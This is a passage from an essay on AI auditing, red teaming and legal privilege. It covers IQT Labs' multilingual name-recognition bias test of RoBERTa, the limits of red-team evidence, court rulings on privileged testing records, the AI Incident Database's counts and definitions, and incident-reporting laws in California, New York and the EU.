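IQT Labs next audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. According to IQT Labs (2022), the firm had a smaller role this time, helping to define general categories of bias and draw up a high-level plan for testing for them. IQT Labs' staff designed and ran the tests and produced the findings, though ZwillGen's guide cites the project as a public audit that "we conducted with In-Q-Tel" (IQT's full name).

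RoBERTa is a component rather than a finished product, so it was hard to decide what to test. In IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Brennen compared the task to judging "the ethical implications of a hammer". The team settled on testing the model as if an analyst were using it to pick out the names in a pile of documents, which is called named-entity recognition.

Calix and Ben-Joseph describe the test in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*. They took 13 classic novels, replaced the characters' names with names from other languages, and measured recall, the share of names the model found. They then divided each language's recall by the recall for English and applied the four-fifths rule. The widely spoken languages all passed. The only failure came when they moved on to rarer languages and tried Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan.

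The model could pass while treating names unequally. If it found 95% of English names and 77% of another language's names, the ratio would be 0.81, a pass, although it would miss 23 names in every hundred instead of 5. Calix and Ben-Joseph chose the strict threshold because they thought other researchers had mistaken small variations for bias. They also found that the model relied on familiar fragments of names, so adding a rare fragment made it overlook many names it would otherwise have found. IQT Labs separately reported two security flaws in software used to run such models, and the developers have since fixed them.

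For the audit, IQT Labs searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for earlier failures of language models and used them to build an "ethical matrix", a table that matches the people a system affects with the ways it could harm them. This gave the team real harms to consider for a model that had no users of its own. However, the method favours harms that somebody has already noticed, and if a model overlooks names from a small community, news outlets may never report it.

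Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) later developed the link between incidents and tests further in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, without the firm's involvement. They noted that each IQT Labs audit had taken months and covered one system once. They turned the name test into software that anyone could rerun, and used it to compare three other named-entity recognition models. The names stay secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass the test.

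Chadda and colleagues connected the test to three AIID incidents involving Facebook, including its failure to flag terrorist propaganda in East African languages. They acknowledged that this was speculative, since only Meta, Facebook's owner, could confirm that name recognition had caused the failures. Their test could show that a model has a similar weakness, but not that fixing it would have prevented the incidents.

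### What red teaming can show

Burt wrote in 2024 that the firm had red teamed "some of the highest profile GenAI systems in the world". The only source for this claim is the firm itself, because client results are confidential and the guide names no clients. The claim cannot be confirmed from the public audits, which involved a video classifier and a language model that fills in missing words. In those audits, the firm measured or planned for bias rather than trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

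Even an outsider with full access to the results could draw only limited conclusions from them. A harmful output proves that the system can produce it, but finding none is weaker evidence that the system is safe. Suppose testers put 300 prompts to the hospital's chatbot and none reveals a patient's data. If the prompts were a random sample of ordinary use, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 100,000 conversations a year would produce about 1,000 leaks. But red team testers choose prompts to cause trouble, so their results do not translate into a failure rate for ordinary patients.

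The organisation around the testers also matters. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who did red teaming or related work. Testing often happened just before release, when it was too late to change the design. Testers rarely used research on real users, and gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One team at a social media platform checked only the keywords on its assigned list. Another tester said managers had stopped the attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

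The study covers 15 main interviews and two pilots, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so it cannot show how common these problems are elsewhere. It does suggest that the firm's method could help, because managers may find a list of legal risks harder to dismiss than a tester's worries, and a written objective at least makes the purpose of the test clear. But it also suggests that a fixed list can narrow a search, as keywords do, and that lawyers can't replace evidence about how patients actually use a chatbot.

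DLA Piper, a much larger law firm, sells a similar service. Its *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes how the firm's lawyers question clients' systems themselves and judge the outputs against the law. The systems they had tested included a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors. DLA Piper had argued in an earlier white paper that ordinary users are much more likely than attackers to trigger harmful answers, and it made such cases a main target. The firm formed an alliance with the company Scale AI for the technical attacks, whereas BNH.AI had included data scientists in its partnership.

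DLA Piper's account is also marketing, with no client names or failure rates. Some of its findings are still useful because they don't flatter the product. Its lawyers write that red teaming reduces risk but cannot eliminate it, and that many clients call them too late. They also found that safeguards often weakened after changes engineers expected to be harmless, such as replacing one model in a larger system. If the hospital's vendor updated the chatbot a week after the red team left, the hospital would need to test it again.

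## Legal privilege and public incident reporting

Every round of testing leaves records of the testers' prompts, the system's answers and the engineers' repairs. Engineers need these records to fix the system. But if a hospital's chatbot gave out other people's results, a patient suing the hospital could use the records to show that it knew, and the case would be stronger if nobody had fixed the fault. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, writing as lawyers at Luminos.Law, warned that companies have a reason to write less down if an opponent may later read it. They proposed using attorney-client privilege to protect the records.

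### The argument for privilege

Privilege covers legal advice but not business advice, so a court first asks why the company ran the test, and most courts look for the primary purpose. The purpose is legal if the hospital's lawyers test the chatbot to find out whether it breaks privacy law. Testing whether patients find the answers clear has a business purpose, even if a lawyer is involved. Eichen and colleagues thought privilege would probably apply to red teaming that lawyers directed in order to advise on compliance, but noted that no court had ruled on the question.

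They recommended that separate teams handle legal and business testing, and modeled this on the litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target. Target had run an ordinary investigation into the breach, while a team from Verizon investigated for the credit card companies. Target's lawyers also set up a task force and hired a second Verizon team to help them give legal advice. The two Verizon teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation. In October 2015, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *In re Target* that most of the disputed documents it examined from the lawyers' investigation were protected from disclosure.

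The order is a weaker precedent for red teaming than the article suggests. The plaintiffs challenged 370 entries on Target's list of withheld documents, and the judge ruled only on a sample. Target had to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board because they concerned business. The judge also accepted that the task force's purpose was to inform the lawyers and not to repair the breach, whereas a red team's findings are of little use unless someone fixes the problems it finds.

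Some of Target's documents had a different protection, the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. An opponent can overcome this protection, but not attorney-client privilege, by showing a substantial need for the material and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Target's opponents failed to show this, partly because they already had the other Verizon team's report. A company whose only red team works for its lawyers would have no second report to give its opponents.

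Outside experts who aren't lawyers can also work under privilege if a lawyer needs them to explain technical matters. Eichen and colleagues advised having an outside law firm hire and direct the experts under a contract that states the legal purpose. They advised against using experts from the vendor that does the company's testing for business purposes. The clearest route to privilege, they wrote, was for the law firm to do the testing itself, which was the service Luminos.Law sold.

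A company can then lose the privilege through waiver if it shows the results to outsiders, including regulators, or to too many of its own staff. Releasing part of a report may also waive privilege over the rest. Courts consider whether the company was seeking an advantage, whether it released only the favourable parts and how much detail it gave. For example, if the hospital told a jury that its chatbot had passed a red team's tests, the patient could fairly ask to see the failures. Eichen and colleagues considered it safest to disclose nothing based on the red teaming, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general.

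Privilege can keep the report from the patient's lawyer, but it does not hide the fault itself. The lawyer can still ask an engineer under oath whether the chatbot ever revealed one patient's results to another, and the engineer has to answer, even if they learned of it only from the report. Without the report, however, the lawyer may not know to ask that question.

### Court decisions since Target

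Capital One tried and failed to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach from consumers who were suing it. Its law firm had formally hired the security company Mandiant after the breach and received the report first. But Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for this kind of work, and according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the court was not satisfied that the report would have looked substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to fifty employees, an accountant and four regulators, and had paid part of the cost from its cybersecurity budget before relabelling the expense as legal, according to the National Law Review. A district judge upheld the order to hand over the report in June 2020, according to Hinshaw's *Capital One Loses Bid to Shield Post-Breach Report from Consumer Plaintiffs* (2020).

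That decision concerned work product, not attorney-client privilege, but it shows that a court may examine why work was done even when a lawyer is named in the contract. According to Faegre Drinker, the magistrate judge treated the report's wide circulation as evidence that the bank wanted it mainly for business and regulatory reasons, and did not say that sharing it had necessarily waived protection. A hospital that red teams every chatbot before launch and sends the results to its managers could face the same objection.

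By December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on red teaming by name, but two decisions had come close. In October 2025, a New York federal court considered a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs that OpenAI had withheld in a copyright case. OpenAI argued that its staff and lawyers had written the prompts after its in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance. As Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, the court found no lawyers' comments or privilege label in the spreadsheet and treated it as a business document. It also ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed messages about technical issues, model training and safety, but protected some that contained legal advice.

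The other decision, *Mobley v. Workday*, favored the company. Derek Mobley accuses the software company Workday of selling a hiring tool that discriminates by race, age and disability. His side asked for the data, code and results of the company's bias tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that all three were privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she ruled this way because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. A public fact sheet that only mentioned the testing did not waive privilege.

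This decision supports the firm's position but sets a stricter condition. Eichen and colleagues had written about testing "at the direction of counsel", but Beeler relied on Workday having shown more than direction. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* treats as decisive the point that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their legal thinking. A red team that follows a lawyer's ranked list of harms may meet this condition. But the client's business staff also contributed to the firm's list, and engineers used the results to improve the product. An opponent could cite both facts as evidence of a business purpose.

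The district judge left Beeler's ruling in place on 24 June 2026. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Workday had not relied on its test results to argue that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh also warns that laws requiring routine bias audits make it easier to argue that such testing is ordinary business. The same would apply to red teaming, since the more often the law requires it, the harder it may be to say that a company did it for legal advice.

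### Whether privilege makes the testing less useful

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what lawyers do to keep breach investigations confidential. They interviewed security teams, lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers, among others, which Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, called remarkable for a law review article. They concluded that lawyers often damage the long-term security of their clients and of society. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers do this mainly by limiting and shaping what staff and consultants write down.

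The firm's advice on red teaming has similar drawbacks. A new vendor will know less about the hospital's chatbot than the one that has been testing it for a year. If only those dealing with legal risk can see the report, the team building the next chatbot may repeat the mistake. All this casts doubt on the claim that privilege leads to better records, but it doesn't prove that privileged red teaming works badly, since the study concerned security breaches and relied on interviews.

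Eichen and colleagues reasonably argue that without any protection, a cautious company might test less or report its results only by telephone. Nobody has compared how much companies test and document with and without privilege, so the size of this effect is unknown. Uncertain protection may combine the disadvantages of having privilege and not having it, because the company restricts the report for fear of waiving privilege and keeps it vague in case a court orders its release anyway.

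Another solution would be to protect investigations even when companies don't run them through lawyers. After a court ruled that the law firm Clark Hill had to hand over an expert analysis of its own breach, Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* proposed that Congress create a separate privilege for work done after a breach. The article argued that trying to fit such work into existing privileges discourages companies from producing useful material and limits how they can use it. A similar rule for AI testing could let engineers share a report with colleagues without losing protection, though it could also leave injured people with less evidence.

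### The firm and the AI Incident Database

Patrick Hall, a co-founder of the firm, was helping to make AI failures public while its lawyers were advising clients on confidentiality. Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, modeling it on aviation's shared accident records. An older AIID page lists Hall, then principal scientist at bnh.ai, as a board member and the leading contributor of incident reports. In 2026, the AIID's *About* page still lists him as a voting board member, but as "a leading contributor" rather than the leading one. An editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with the most submissions.

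The firm also relied on public incident records in its own work, including Burt and Hall's O'Reilly article and the 2021 analysis with IQT. Its containment checklist lists AI incident databases among the parties an organisation might inform.

The AIID's early totals are counts of reports, not incidents. In the AIID, an incident is one event and a report is usually a news article about it, so if twenty newspapers covered the hospital's missed cancers, the database could hold twenty reports of one incident. The AIID describes its initial collection as more than 1,000 "incident reports", and the 1,200 that Burt and Hall cited in 2020 were also reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the database as holding up to 1,200 "documented cases" of AI failure, which could be misread as 1,200 separate events.

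*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a copy of the database from 10 March 2025, or about five reports per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. At that average, 1,200 reports would cover roughly 240 incidents. The paper's totals are the latest published for both incidents and reports, but the database has grown since. Its 2026 leaderboard credits the top three entries with 1,151 new incidents between them, so the total is probably well over 1,100, unless the site credits some incidents to more than one submitter.

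The AIID's definition of an incident is narrower than the firm's. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. It uses "issue" for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. It also counts events with the same cause, similar harm and the same system as "variants" of a known incident, whereas Burt and Hall's definition left open how to handle repeated failures. The hospital's ten missed cancers could then be one incident with several variants.

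Richards and colleagues found official responses to only 48 of the 962 incidents, although the database's editors had been inviting developers and operators to explain what went wrong. The database therefore depends on journalists, who rarely learn enough about a fault to explain how other engineers could avoid it. Fear of lawsuits is one plausible reason companies don't respond, but embarrassment or indifference could also explain the figures.

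### Reporting an event without releasing the analysis

The firm's checklist covers incidents that an organisation is already dealing with, while its later article covers what lawyers learn from tests. The checklist suggests informing the public only "if necessary or appropriate", and its next step lists legal privilege as something to consider.

The firm's definition of an incident still makes the two hard to separate, because it is broad enough to include a leak that a red team provokes in a test, even if no patient's data has escaped. The AIID would call such a leak an issue rather than an incident. By the firm's definition, then, its later advice was to keep a large class of AI incidents confidential.

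A company can avoid much of the conflict by separating the event from its lawyers' analysis. The hospital could announce that its model had missed ten cancers of one rare type between March and May, that it had stopped using the model, and that it was recalling patients. Privilege does not protect facts like these. The hospital would not have to reveal whether its lawyers think it was negligent. The announcement may still prompt lawsuits, and a careful lawyer would check that it did not borrow from a privileged report.

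The cause is what other hospitals most need to know, but it's harder to share. Suppose the training scans contained almost no examples of the rare cancer. If only the lawyers' investigation established this, publishing it could reveal facts on which their analysis relied and jeopardize privilege for the rest of the report. If the hospital's engineers established it in a separate investigation, the same separation that protected Target's legal documents would let the hospital publish the finding without disclosing the lawyers' work. However, patients suing the hospital could also obtain the engineers' records.

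In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) takes a similar view from the perspective of the database, and accepts that companies and governments have not come to share incidents as those behind the AIID had hoped. A detailed record of harm would help a plaintiff's lawyer, so the companies best able to explain failures are also the most reluctant to record them. McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability.

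At the hospital, a lawyer might tell the engineers that the next model must reach a set detection rate for the rare cancer, without giving them the legal analysis. This would make the next model safer even if the hospital published nothing. However, the engineers might solve the wrong problem if they didn't know why the requirement existed, and the OpenAI ruling suggests that their messages about it wouldn't automatically be protected. The requirement also wouldn't help a second hospital using the same model.

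McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where reporting is already familiar and less contentious. This would cover only a small share of AI incidents, since few of those in the firm's analysis with IQT involved an attacker.

### Reporting duties in force

Some developers must now report incidents by law. The laws in California, New York and the EU differ in whom they cover and when they apply.

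| Law | Who must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of those models, without undue delay | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
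| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems, with deadlines that depend on the harm | Postponed with the other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponement came from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. McGregor points to a US bill, H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, that would define the main incident terms and create a path to federal reporting.

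A company that is legally required to report an event does not have to hand over its lawyers' opinion of it. But Eichen and colleagues warned that intentionally disclosing privileged material to a regulator can waive privilege, and Beeler counted it in Workday's favour that the company had not given its test data to a regulator. A company that must report therefore has reason to write a separate factual account for the authorities.

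These reports may not reach the public either. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. That makes the reports less useful to the AIID, but it may make companies more candid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems served both learning and accountability. People who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer what went wrong. Wei and Heim suggested that governments might need separate systems, such as a voluntary one where companies share lessons and another where citizens' reports could lead to an audit.
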